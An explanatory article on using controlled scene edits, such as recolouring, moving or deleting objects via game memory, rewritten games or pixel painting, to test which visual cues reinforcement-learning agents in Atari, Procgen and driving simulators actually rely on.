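# Editing scenes to test what visual reinforcement-learning agents rely on

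## What scene editing tests and how visual agents are built

Scene editing tests which features of an image a trained agent uses to choose its actions. The agent is a program that receives pictures from a video game or driving simulator and outputs an action for each one, such as pushing a joystick left or pressing a brake. In a scene edit, an experimenter changes one feature of what the agent sees, or of the world that produces it, keeps everything else the same, and measures how the agent's behaviour changes.

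A driving agent that brakes when a red car appears ahead may be responding to the car as a solid object in its lane that it could hit. It may instead be responding to the colour, since brake lights and stop signs are also red, and red in the middle of the image may have coincided with slowing down often enough during training for colour alone to trigger braking. Or it may be responding to the car's outline, a block of hard edges against smooth tarmac. An agent using any of these cues would brake at the same moment, but if the car were blue, the agent that relied on colour would drive into it.

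A cue is a feature that an agent could use in this way, and the agent's reliance on a cue is how much its behaviour changes when only that cue changes. Red, in the example, would be a shortcut, which is a cue that works in training but is not what the task is about. Object identity is what an object does in the game, whatever it looks like. An agent tracks identity if it responds the same way to a red car, a blue car and a delivery van in the same spot, all of which it could hit.

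Repainting the car changes only how the scene looks, so a competent agent should carry on as before. If the car is deleted or moved to the next lane, the driving problem changes and the agent should do something different. *KAGE-Bench* (2026) is a set of test environments built around changes in appearance. It varies one thing at a time, such as the background, the lighting or how the characters are drawn, while keeping the dynamics and rewards fixed.

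### From game state to action

A game or simulator draws each image from its state, the internal variables that record things like positions, speeds and the score. The agent usually has no access to these variables. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presented the first deep network to learn control directly from screen images by trial and error. The program received the image, the reward, a signal for the end of the game and the list of legal moves, but not the emulator's internal variables. An image contains less information than the state. For example, a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

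Before the picture reaches the network, a preprocessing step shrinks and simplifies it into the observation, the image or images that the agent receives. Mnih and colleagues started from frames of 210 by 160 pixels in a palette of 128 colours, turned them grey, scaled them down, cropped a square of 84 by 84 pixels around the playing area, and stacked the last four squares so that movement was visible. These steps limit what a scene edit can test. In grey, two colours of equal brightness become the same number, so recolouring an enemy makes it lighter or darker to the network, or changes nothing. An agent built like this cannot rely on hue, though a person watching the colour screen might think it does. It also cannot use anything in the part of the screen that the crop removes.

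The observation then passes through a convolutional network. The first layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter responds strongly wherever its pattern occurs, such as a vertical edge or a bright spot. Later layers respond to patterns among those outputs. The 2013 network had sixteen filters of 8 by 8 pixels, then thirty-two of 4 by 4, then a layer of 256 units connected to every output of the previous layer. The better-known 2015 version, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes, had three convolutional layers and played 49 games. Every game used the same design, but a network trained on one game could not play another well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. No part of such a network is labelled "ball" or "enemy". Training strengthens whatever patterns help, and these may or may not match the boundaries of objects.

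In most designs, the network gives each action a score, called a logit, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities from which the agent samples its action. The policy is the rule that maps an observation to these probabilities. A driving agent may instead output amounts of steering, throttle and brake. The network often also produces a value estimate, a single-number prediction of the return from the current step onward. The return is the total reward collected in an episode, such as the points scored before the last life is lost. Training algorithms usually use a discounted version, in which a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1.

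The agent's action changes the game state, the game draws a new frame, and the loop repeats. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) presents this process as a causal diagram that runs from game state through pixels, network and logits to the action, and then to behaviour over many frames. An experimenter can edit the game state or the pixels and measure the effect on the logits, the action or the episode's return.

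### Learning from reward and learning from demonstrations

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, collects rewards, and adjusts its network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Four algorithms appear repeatedly in the experiments.

- **DQN** (deep Q-network), the method of Mnih and colleagues, learns for each action an estimate of the return that would follow it, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It has no separate output for probabilities.
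- **A2C** (advantage actor-critic) trains a policy and a value estimate together, and makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the value estimate had predicted. OpenAI, which published code for it, describes it as the synchronous form of an older algorithm, A3C: several copies of the agent play a short stretch in parallel, and the update waits for all of them.
- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reuses each batch of experience for several updates and clips the objective, so that training gains nothing by pushing an action's probability more than, say, 20 per cent away from where it stood.
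- **IMPALA**, from Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, has many actors play and send their experience to a central learner, with a correction for the fact that the actors run slightly outdated copies of the policy.

IMPALA can refer to an algorithm or a network. Espeholt and colleagues introduced the algorithm and also described a deeper network with fifteen convolutional layers, which later researchers used without the algorithm. In a paper on Procgen games, "IMPALA" may therefore mean a PPO agent that uses this network.

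The training seed is a random number that sets the agent's starting weights and the order of its levels in each training run. Different seeds produce different agents, which may rely on different cues.

Imitation learning uses no reward. An expert demonstrates the task, and the network learns to reproduce the expert's actions. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes the two approaches by their feedback. Reinforcement learning uses a reward signal, while imitation learning uses the gap between the agent's behaviour and the demonstrations. The simplest form of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, is supervised learning with the image as the input and the expert's action as the correct output. Many of the driving policies that researchers have tested with scene edits were trained this way.

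*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) trained an imitation-learning driver and a reinforcement-learning driver in the same simulator. The imitation driver learned from about 14 hours of human driving, in which each camera image was paired with the driver's action and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection". The reinforcement-learning driver used no human recordings and trained with A3C for 10 million simulation steps, roughly twelve days of non-stop driving. Its reward rose with speed and progress towards the goal, and fell with collision damage and overlap with the sidewalk or the opposite lane.

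A cloned policy can do very well on recorded data while relying on the wrong cue. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a cloned driver whose camera shows the dashboard as well as the road. A dashboard light comes on as soon as the human brakes, so in the recordings the light predicts braking whether or not the policy detects a pedestrian. On the road, the light stays off until the policy itself brakes, so a policy that relies on the light does not brake. They produced a similar effect in Pong by printing the expert's previous action on the screen, which lowered the policies' error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered their scores in play.

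Reinforcement learning partly protects against this mistake, because a policy that waited for the light would hit things during training and lose reward. But it doesn't stop a policy from relying on a cue that stays reliable throughout training. If every obstacle in the training town were red, a policy that braked for red would earn the same reward as one that braked for obstacles.

### Atari, Procgen and driving simulators

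The first test bed is a collection of 1980s console games for the Atari 2600, which researchers run in an emulator. The games differ from one another, but each one hardly varies from play to play. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) complain that agents in these games "perpetually encounter near-identical states", which makes it impossible to tell whether they have learned a relevant skill or roughly memorised a route. An enemy usually keeps the same colours and outline, and often the same starting place, so an agent has had little chance to learn which of these matters. Almost any scene edit also risks producing an off-distribution image, meaning one unlike anything the agent saw in training.

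Cobbe and colleagues built Procgen as a remedy. In its sixteen small games, a program generates every level, choosing the layout, the artwork, and where and when things appear. The agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and has fifteen actions. In the default set-up, it trains with PPO and the IMPALA network. In generalisation tests, it trains on 500 levels and then plays levels drawn from the full range. The agent therefore receives colour information, unlike DQN, which uses greyscale images, but it gets little information about motion because the default set-up shows one frame at a time.

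Randomizing levels breaks the correlation between some cues but not others. In CoinRun, the game from which Procgen grew, the layout changes from level to level, but the coin is always at the end. An agent that heads for the coin therefore collects the same reward as one that heads for the end of the level.

Driving simulators are the third test bed, and a common choice is CARLA, the open-source simulator of Dosovitskiy and colleagues. It renders a three-dimensional town with buildings, cars and pedestrians, and lets a program control the weather, lighting and traffic density. The first release offered eighteen combinations of weather and lighting. CARLA also provides the exact position of every moving object, so an experimenter can locate the object to edit. It picks each vehicle's paint at random from a set of finishes for that model, and each pedestrian's clothes from a set of outfits.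 A driver trained in this traffic meets cars of several colours, so learning to "brake for red" would help it less than in the opening example. CARLA can also produce images in which each pixel has only a class label, such as road, vehicle or pedestrian, and an agent that drives from those images never receives the paint colour.

### What success and saliency maps leave open

Watching an agent succeed shows that it uses some cue, or mixture of cues, that worked in the situations it met. If several cues always occur together, they all predict the same behaviour, so watching for longer can't show which ones the agent uses. Cobbe and colleagues showed how misleading success can be by training agents on a fixed sequence of levels. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the levels came in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing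 general about the game.

Researchers have often tried to look inside the agent with a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that are said to matter most to a network's output. Atrey and colleagues distinguish four families:

- Gradient maps (or Jacobian maps) mark the pixels where a tiny change in value would alter the output most.
- Perturbation maps blur or mask one small region after another and mark the regions where this changes the output most.
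- Object maps first find whole objects in the picture, then mask each one and score it by the change in the output.
- Attention maps display the weights that a component built into the network assigns to different regions of the image.

The boundaries between attention, perturbation and gradient methods are a matter of convention. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) classifies object masking as perturbation. Under that classification, it counts fifteen works that use attention, ten that use perturbation and seven that use gradients. Most of the experiments were on Atari games.

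All of these maps show where in the image something mattered, but they can't show which of the red car's properties mattered, because its colour, edges and position all occupy the same pixels. The map highlights the car whichever property the agent brakes for. Atrey and colleagues argue more generally that many human concepts can correspond to one set of pixels, so a change in output when those pixels change does not single out the concept a viewer has in mind.

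Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use saliency maps extensively to follow agents through training. They too hold that these attention measurements alone cannot establish that a policy uses the features they highlight. They add that the maps are sensitive to an object's size, colour and edges, so a bright patch over the car may partly reflect that the car is large and sharply outlined. They therefore pair their maps with tests of behaviour.

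Perturbation maps also alter the image, but a blur over the car weakens its colour and outline and hides the obstacle, all at once. It also produces a picture that no game state would. The network's response to such a picture may be a poor guide to its response to a blue car. Researchers have seldom followed up with a more direct experiment. Of 46 claims about agents that Atrey and colleagues collected from papers using saliency maps, three came with such evidence.

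## Turning a claim about an agent into a set of edits

Hardly any result could contradict the claim "the agent attends to the car". An agent that brakes can be said to have attended to the car, but so can one that drives on, since it may have judged the car harmless. Atrey and colleagues found claims of this kind among the 46 they collected. One was that an agent playing Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and shoots enemies, had noticed a diver, misunderstood it as an enemy and fired. They object that it is unclear how anyone could falsify a claim about "misunderstanding".

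*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) first recommends stating hypotheses specific enough to be proved wrong. In its stronger examples, the hypothesis is that changing one named thing should change another. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also asks for clear criteria of success and failure. For a scene edit, this means writing down beforehand which action to expect under each explanation.

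### The claim template

Atrey and colleagues propose a standard form for claims that start from a saliency map:

*X* is salient ⇒ the agent has learned *R*, resulting in *B*.

*X* is the set of concepts a person can name in the picture, such as bricks or cars. *R* is the learned representation, which the network computes from the pixels. *B* is behaviour over many frames. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, people often say that agents learn to aim at tunnels through the wall. In the template, the claim is that the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. An experimenter can test this version by shifting the tunnel sideways. If the agent keeps sending the ball to the old spot, the claim is wrong.

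A vaguer claim from their collection concerns Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. It holds that the agent correctly ignores the distant cars at the upper right and focuses on the more dangerous ones at the lower left. One way to rewrite it is:

- *X*: the cars in the lanes just ahead of the chicken.
- *R*: the gap between the chicken's path and the nearest car in the next lane.
- *B*: the chicken waits when the gap is short and steps forward when it is long, whatever the far lanes contain.

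If the claim is true, widening the gap should make the chicken go, and rearranging the far lanes should change nothing. If rearranging the far lanes changes the agent's actions as often as changing the gap does, the claim is false. The Seaquest claim can also be made testable by swapping the diver for an enemy in the same place and comparing how often the agent fires.

The part about saliency can be dropped when no saliency map is involved. The representation *R* can't be observed directly, so an edit tests it only through the behaviour *B*. If two representations lead to the same behaviour under every edit, the test can't tell them apart, so the choice of edits matters a great deal.

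### Five readings of one response

Suppose an agent waits at the kerb whenever a red car approaches. At least five readings fit:

- Object identity: it waits for anything that is about to run it over, however the game draws it.
- Colour: it waits when a car-sized patch of red appears anywhere on the screen.
- Outline: it waits when a car-shaped contour appears anywhere, in any colour.
- Position: it waits when anything at all occupies the stretch of lane beside its path.
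- A correlated cue elsewhere: it waits because of some other part of the picture that has always accompanied an approaching car.

The correlated cue is the easiest to overlook. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in Pong. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. PPO agents trained on the game use the opponent's paddle in this way, although their saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles. A list of readings that covered only the ball would have missed this one.

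### A worked example with seven edits

In this hypothetical example, a figure crosses a road one lane at a time and loses a life if a car hits it. All the cars are identical red sprites, and all of them move. A lamp on the kerb lights up when a car in the next lane is about to reach the figure's path. The agent learned by reinforcement learning from stacks of four colour frames, so it can detect motion, but it has no memory beyond those frames. In the test scene, the figure stands at the kerb, a car approaches from the left in the next lane, the lamp is lit, and the agent waits.

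The experimenter makes seven separate edits to this scene and keeps the lamp lit in all of them:

1. Recolour: the car turns blue and keeps its outline.
2. Same colour, another shape: a red disc replaces the car.
3. Outline only: a thin grey contour of the car remains, with road showing through it.
4. Removal: the car disappears.
5. Move: the car goes to the farthest lane, where it cannot hit the figure on its next step.
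6. New look, same role: a round green vehicle replaces the car.
7. Same look, harmless role: the red car stands parked just short of the figure's path.

In edits 1, 2, 3 and 6 the object moves as the car did and can still hit the figure. Each reading then makes a prediction:

| Edit | Identity | Colour | Outline | Position | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recolour | waits | steps | waits | waits | waits |
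| 2. Same colour, another shape | waits | waits | steps | waits | waits |
| 3. Outline only | waits | steps | waits | waits | waits |
| 4. Removal | steps | steps | steps | steps | waits |
| 5. Move | steps | waits | waits | steps | waits |
| 6. New look, same role | waits | steps | steps | waits | waits |
| 7. Same look, harmless role | steps | waits | waits | waits | waits |

A real agent would probably use a mix of cues, so an edit would make it somewhat more or less likely to wait. The choice of replacement colour also matters. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) point out in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that yellow combines the red and green channels in the colour images that such agents receive. A yellow car would therefore still contain the red signal that the recolouring was meant to remove.

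Edit 7 is the hardest to get right. If the experimenter only switched off collisions, the picture would stay the same, so a policy without memory would give the same action probabilities and the agent would wait under every reading, including identity. The car's harmless role must therefore be visible in the observation, as it is here because the car does not move. HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games by Blüml and colleagues, includes a related edit that stops all the cars in Freeway, which makes crossing trivial.

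An agent that waits for anything moving towards its path would also match the identity column. Such an agent does track identity, though it may have no category of "car". Distinguishing it from an agent that has one would require a test with a harmless moving object.

### Which pairs separate which readings

Edits are most useful in pairs. The next table shows which readings survive each combination of results.

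| Pair | Steps, then waits | Waits, then steps | Steps both times | Waits both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recolour (1) and another shape (2) | colour | outline | none of the five | identity, position, lamp |
| Removal (4) and move (5) | colour, outline | none of the five | identity, position | lamp |
| New look, same role (6) and same look, harmless role (7) | colour, outline | identity | none of the five | position, lamp |

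Two edits with two possible results each can distinguish at most four readings, so no pair is enough to tell all the readings apart. No three of these seven edits are enough either, but four are: recolour, another shape, removal and the parked car. Only the parked car separates identity from position, because an agent that waits for anything beside its path responds correctly to the other six edits.

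The last pair of edits in the table first changes an object's look but keeps its role, then changes its role but keeps its look. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested human players on a platform game edited in a similar way. They drew the enemy and the spikes as coins and ice cream, and the key and the door as spikes and enemies, without changing the rules. Players took 6.1 minutes on average, compared with 1.8 minutes in the original game and 4.3 minutes when the objects were drawn as plain coloured blocks. The misleading images slowed players more than the plain blocks did, so players were using appearance to guess what objects did.

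Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement-learning agent on two versions of a simpler game, one with ordinary graphics and one with the textures replaced. The agent needed about four million actions to solve each. We can infer little from this about which cues the trained agent relied on, because it learned each version from scratch. To measure reliance, the experimenter has to edit the game after training.

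### Why removal is not enough

The obvious first test is to remove the car. Four of the five readings predict that the agent will then step out, so that result would rule out only the lamp as the sole cue. Like a saliency map, it would show that something about the car matters, but not whether it is the car's identity, colour, outline or position, because removing the car removes all four.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes the same point about a technique that copies internal signals from one run of a network into another. A positive result is evidence about whatever differed between the two inputs. Comparing a red car with a blue car therefore gives a more specific result than comparing a scene with a car to one without, because those scenes differ in many ways.

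Removing a cue and checking whether the response disappears tests whether the cue is necessary. A sufficiency test keeps the cue and removes everything else. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) gives working definitions of both terms for classifiers. A feature's value is necessary for an output if changing that feature alone can change the output. It is sufficient if no change to the other features changes the output while that feature is held fixed.

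Recolouring the car tests whether red is necessary. The red disc is only a weak test of whether red is sufficient, because it still moves towards the figure, occupies the same stretch of lane and has the lit lamp beside it. An agent that ignored colour could also wait for it. A stronger test would put the disc in the far lane and switch off the lamp. If the agent still waited, that would suggest red is sufficient, though the edited picture would be further off-distribution.

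When an agent combines cues, a cue can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this for internal signals using logic gates, and their reasoning also applies to visible cues. An agent that waits only for something both red *and* car-shaped steps out in front of the blue car and the red disc, because each cue is necessary but not sufficient. None of the five simple readings predicts this result. An agent that waits for anything red *or* car-shaped waits for the blue car because of its outline and for the disc because of its colour, since either cue is sufficient. On those two edits, it is indistinguishable from an agent that tracks identity. The round green vehicle distinguishes them, because it has neither cue and the red-or-car-shaped agent steps out. Whole objects can be redundant in the same way, for instance when a red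 light and a pedestrian would each make a driver brake.

A cue-conflict test is another way to separate cues that always went together in training. It sets them against each other and records which one the agent follows. In the road game, the figure might have to cross in front of either a blue car or a red disc. The test measures preference, which is not quite the same as reliance. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that an image classifier may follow a cue in a conflict because it is more conspicuous, and may still depend heavily on the cue that loses. They instead weakened one kind of cue at a time. A standard network kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture and 28 per cent when they scrambled small-scale shape, although conflict tests had given such networks a reputation for relying on texture.

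Preference scores can also hide how little a network responds to either cue. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a classifier that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures, which has the same shape-to-texture ratio as one that recognises 80 per cent and 20 per cent. Researchers testing a game-playing agent can avoid this problem by reporting how often it responded to each cue and how often it responded to neither.

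### What training left undecided

In the road game, every car was red and had the same outline, and nothing else was red or car-shaped. Waiting in response to red therefore earned the same return as waiting in response to danger. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that perform equally well on new data of the kind used in training.

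The design of the network can partly determine which policy a training run produces. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using shape, location or the number of white pixels, which differed because the moons were smaller. It used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. The network was fully connected, so every pixel had its own weights. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut.

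In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) deliberately trained classifiers on simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on figures in which these cues disagreed. Three network designs all favoured colour, and repeated runs from different starting weights gave much the same ranking of cues. Scimeca and colleagues attribute this to simplicity, because far more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one. When they repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, none of the three cues they had listed (age, gender and ethnicity) fully accounted for the networks' accuracy. The networks were apparently using something that wasn't on the list, and any table of predictions can omit a cue in the same way.

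A modest number of exceptions in training can change how well a classifier recognises objects when cues conflict. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew handwritten digits in textures and fitted simple classifiers on top of fixed networks. When the texture always matched the digit in training, the classifiers named the right digit in only 0.5 per cent of images where texture and digit disagreed. They were right in 38 per cent of such images when the texture had matched three times out of four, and in 59 per cent when it had matched only as often as chance.

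Reinforcement learning leaves the same kind of gap. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 PPO agents to reach a particular coloured shape in a maze, some of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then had the agents choose between two objects, a choice the training reward had never covered. A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 per cent of the other pairs. Shape influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, whereas Ramanauskas and Şimşek found in another maze that preferences could change with the training seed alone.

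All the cars in the road game's training were red, so nothing there separated being a car from being red. If the agent steps out in front of a blue car, the edit shows how it extrapolates from that training, but does not establish that it never understood what a car is. An agent that waits for the blue car is also extrapolating, in the way a person would hope. Testing whether such an agent can learn object identity would take a different training game, with cars in many colours and shapes and some harmless red objects, so that waiting for everything red would reduce the agent's reward.

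## Making the edit without changing anything else

The road-game example left out how an experimenter turns a car blue, deletes it or parks it without changing the rest of the game. The experimenter has to find where the program keeps the car's colour or position, change it there, and then find out what else changed. The edit can go into the console's memory, a rewritten version of the game, the program that generates levels, a simulator's list of objects, or the finished picture.

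### Distortion, semantics-preserving and fat-hand edits

Atrey and colleagues classify interventions by whether they change the pixels, the game state, or the semantic concepts (the things in the scene that the claim is about).

| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concepts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | same | same | adding noise too faint for a person to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | same | mirroring the wall of bricks in Breakout |
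| Fat-hand | change | changes | change by accident | moving the player to a new position |

Moving the player is a fat-hand edit because it changes several things at once. Suppose an experimenter moves the player next to an enemy in Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, to test whether the agent avoids nearby enemies. The move also changes the distances to all the other enemies and the passages within reach. If the agent then turns left, any of these changes could be the reason.

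Whether an edit preserves the concepts depends on the claim being tested. Mirroring the wall in Breakout keeps the tunnel, so it suits a test of whether the agent aims at tunnels, but it would ruin a test of whether the agent prefers the left side. The classification also doesn't cover deliberate changes to one concept. Deleting a car, for example, changes the pixels, the state and the concepts, but it is a fat-hand edit only if it also changes something the experimenter meant to leave alone, such as by making the cars behind it speed up.

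Two edits from different classes can produce the same image. An experimenter can turn a car blue in the game's memory or paint it blue in the finished image, and if every pixel matches, a policy without memory responds identically to both. The choice still matters because an edit to the game state carries over into later frames, and the game's own program draws the result.

### Writing to the console's memory

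Atari games come as closed programs, so researchers can't simply change the line of code that sets a car's colour, but they have very little memory to search. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes a console with 128 bytes of working memory and no stored copy of the picture. The processor sets the colours and shapes of the sprites, playfield and background while the television draws each line. Many of the positions, speeds and colours in a running game therefore sit somewhere in those 128 bytes.

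HackAtari (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes bytes in the game's memory during play. In Freeway, for example, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing zero to all of them turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and writing the same number to all of them makes the cars travel side by side. An experimenter can write to memory at every step, write only when the game resets, or leave the memory alone and replace the reward.

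Finding the right RAM cell takes some searching. OC-Atari's *Causative RAM* describes a script that writes to every cell and checks for changes in a chosen rectangle of the screen. OC-Atari's *Alter RAM while playing* describes another tool, which lets a person pause a game, type a new value into one cell, see the effect on screen and save a snapshot of the emulator.

Memory edits work on agents trained in the ordinary emulator, including agents that other researchers trained and published, and they take almost no computing time. But they can change only what the game keeps in memory. In Kangaroo, a game of climbing ladders, the ladder positions are not in memory, so HackAtari cannot move them. Some edits also change more than intended. Blüml and colleagues note that recolouring the background of ChopperCommand, a helicopter game, also recolours the enemies. A test of whether the agent relies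 on the background would then also test whether it recognises enemies in new colours.

### How LazyEnemy freezes Pong's opponent

LazyEnemy is a HackAtari edit that breaks the usual link between the height of the opponent's paddle and the height of the ball while the ball is travelling towards the agent. It works as follows:

1. Find the cell that controls the opponent's height. Two cells, 21 and 50, contain it. Writing to cell 50 achieves nothing, because the program does not use that value and replaces it at the next step. Writing to cell 21 moves the paddle.
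2. Work out which way the ball is going. The 2024 version compares the ball's position at this step with its position at the previous one. Blüml and colleagues instead read the cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed, which is positive when the ball is moving towards the agent.
3. If the ball is approaching the agent, write an old height into cell 21. In the 2024 version this is the height at which the opponent hit the ball, and in the later one it is the paddle's previous height.
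4. Repeat this at every step until the agent hits the ball. The ball then reverses direction, the writing stops, and the opponent follows the ball as usual.

The two versions should behave almost identically during a rally. They could differ right after a point if the ball starts moving towards the agent before the opponent has hit it, because there is no last hit to take the height from.

The edit changes the relation between the ball and the opponent's paddle. The opponent keeps its usual size and colour, and the game's own program still draws every frame. An agent that follows the ball can play as before, but one that follows the opponent's paddle should stay near the height of the opponent's last shot and miss balls that arrive elsewhere. Agents trained on ordinary Pong do score far worse against this opponent.

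As a side effect, LazyEnemy probably makes the game slightly easier, because the opponent starts chasing the agent's return from wherever it froze and so has less time to reach the ball. This makes the test more convincing, since a drop in the agent's score could not be due to a harder game.

### Rewriting the game

In a rewritten game, the experimenter can change a variable by name instead of searching for memory cells. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *ToyBox*, rebuilt Atari games because it was impractical to view or change what was happening inside the emulated originals. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes a suite of three games: Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. Toybox divides each game's data into a configuration, which normally stays the same for a whole episode, and a state, which can change from frame to frame. An experimenter can pause at any frame,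 export the state, change it and resume. In one Amidar test, a few lines of code replace all the enemies with five new ones that chase the player.

Tosch and colleagues used Breakout to test the common claim that agents aim at tunnels. For each brick, they removed all the other bricks in its column, which left a tunnel blocked by one brick. They then recorded how long a trained PPO agent took to hit that brick. An agent that aimed at tunnels should have hit it quickly wherever the tunnel was. This agent was quick to hit the bricks in one column near the centre. It was somewhat slower with the column to the left of that one and a few bricks at the upper left, and took about equally long to hit each of the others. Foley and colleagues ran the same test on two PPO agents. The one with 10 million training steps tended to send the ball to the right of the screen, and the one with 50 million sent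 it to the centre column, whatever the wall looked like.

Even with full access to the state, an edit can fail because of how the game works. Tosch and colleagues concluded from watching Amidar that its enemies follow fixed loops, which the original program probably stores as a table of positions. If an experimenter moves such an enemy, it jumps back to the next position in the table one step later. Toybox therefore offers other movement rules, such as turning at random or chasing the player. But switching rules is a larger edit than moving one enemy, so the edited game should be compared with one that uses the same new rule.

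*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and larger suite, with more than 45 games. It lets an experimenter change a game's rules and artwork before it starts, or adjust its state after every step. This allows changes that memory edits cannot make, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. Its ready-made options include LazyEnemy and an opponent whose random movements break the link between paddle and ball throughout the rally. The game state also includes the key used to generate random numbers, so an edited and an unedited copy that start from the same state can draw the same random numbers.

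A rewritten game isn't quite the same as the original. Foley and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to match Atari's physics exactly, bugs included, because so much of it is implemented in hardware and lookup tables. Tosch and colleagues trained thirty agents per game on each version, ten with each of three algorithms, and found broadly similar scores in Breakout and Amidar. The Space Invaders scores were not comparable because Toybox has only the first level.

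For JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues had one language-model agent write out each game's rules from manuals and documentation, and another compare those rules with the new code. People then played the new version and the original side by side. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping across ice floes, and reversing the direction of the ice normally removes one block from it. The new code waived this penalty once the igloo was complete. No manual mentioned this exception, but the original game turned out to have it too.

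Delfosse and colleagues do not expect a policy trained in one simulator to work directly in another, however closely the two match. Researchers therefore have to train an agent in the rewritten game before testing it there, so they cannot test published Atari agents this way. This training is less of an obstacle than it was, because JAXtari trains a PPO agent on pixel input for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor.

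### Level generators, image files and object lists

Procgen's games are open source, so an experimenter can edit both the program that lays out the levels and the image files it uses. Changing an image file is cleaner because it leaves positions, collisions and rewards unchanged. But the original images may differ in ways their file names don't indicate. Ramanauskas and Şimşek wanted to compare colour and shape in Procgen's Maze game, using lines and gems as goals. The original yellow gem was a slightly different yellow from the yellow line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it, so the researchers drew new lines and gems in eight pure colours.

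They also changed the level generator. In some of the original mazes, an agent could reach one object only by walking over the other, so its first pick-up didn't show which one it preferred. They removed the dead ends that caused this. Changing the generator needs care, because if the new code draws even one more or one fewer random number than the old code, everything generated after that point may differ. The same level number then produces a different maze, and the experimenter is comparing two levels instead of two versions of one level.

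In a driving simulator such as CARLA, a program can list the vehicles and pedestrians, then delete one, move it, or replace it with one of a different model or colour. The simulator redraws the whole scene, so shadows and reflections change to match. But if the experimenter deletes a car, the traffic behind it moves up, and after a few seconds the edited and unedited scenes differ in many places. The agent's first response after the edit is therefore easier to interpret than its whole journey. Even two unedited runs may diverge unless the experimenter fixes the simulator's time step and random seeds.

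### Painting over pixels

An experimenter who has only the images can still edit them. This is often the only choice for recorded driving, where researchers have erased pedestrians by inpainting (filling the gap with plausible background) and then checked whether an object detector still finds them. Painting doesn't change the game state or any pixel outside the painted area.

A game draws each picture from its state. Painting over the pixels skips that step, so it can create a picture that the game could not draw. Leaving aside the console's registers, the Atari's 128 bytes of memory can be in at most 2¹⁰²⁴ different states, while a screen of 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours could in principle show 2²³⁵²⁰⁰ different pictures. Almost none of those pictures can therefore come from a game state.

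A careful edit produces a picture close to those the game draws, but this is easy to get wrong. A grey rectangle over a car also covers the lane markings. Blurring mixes neighbouring colours into shades the game never uses. An erased car may leave its shadow on the road. The network was never trained on such pictures, so if it behaves oddly, the cause may be the patch or the stray shadow rather than the missing car.

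Painting over an object can also cause problems as the game continues, because the object is still in the game's state. If an experimenter paints out Pong's opponent, the ball still bounces off the invisible paddle, and invisible cars in Freeway can still knock the chicken back. Painting therefore tests how an agent copes when it can't see an object. To test how it plays when the object is gone, the experimenter has to delete the object from the state. Both tests are reasonable, but a claim about danger requires the second one.

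HackAtari can also swap colours in the finished picture by replacing every pixel of one value with another. This works in any Atari game, but it recolours everything that shares the value. It is also slow, so Delfosse and colleagues recommend it for testing agents but not for training them.

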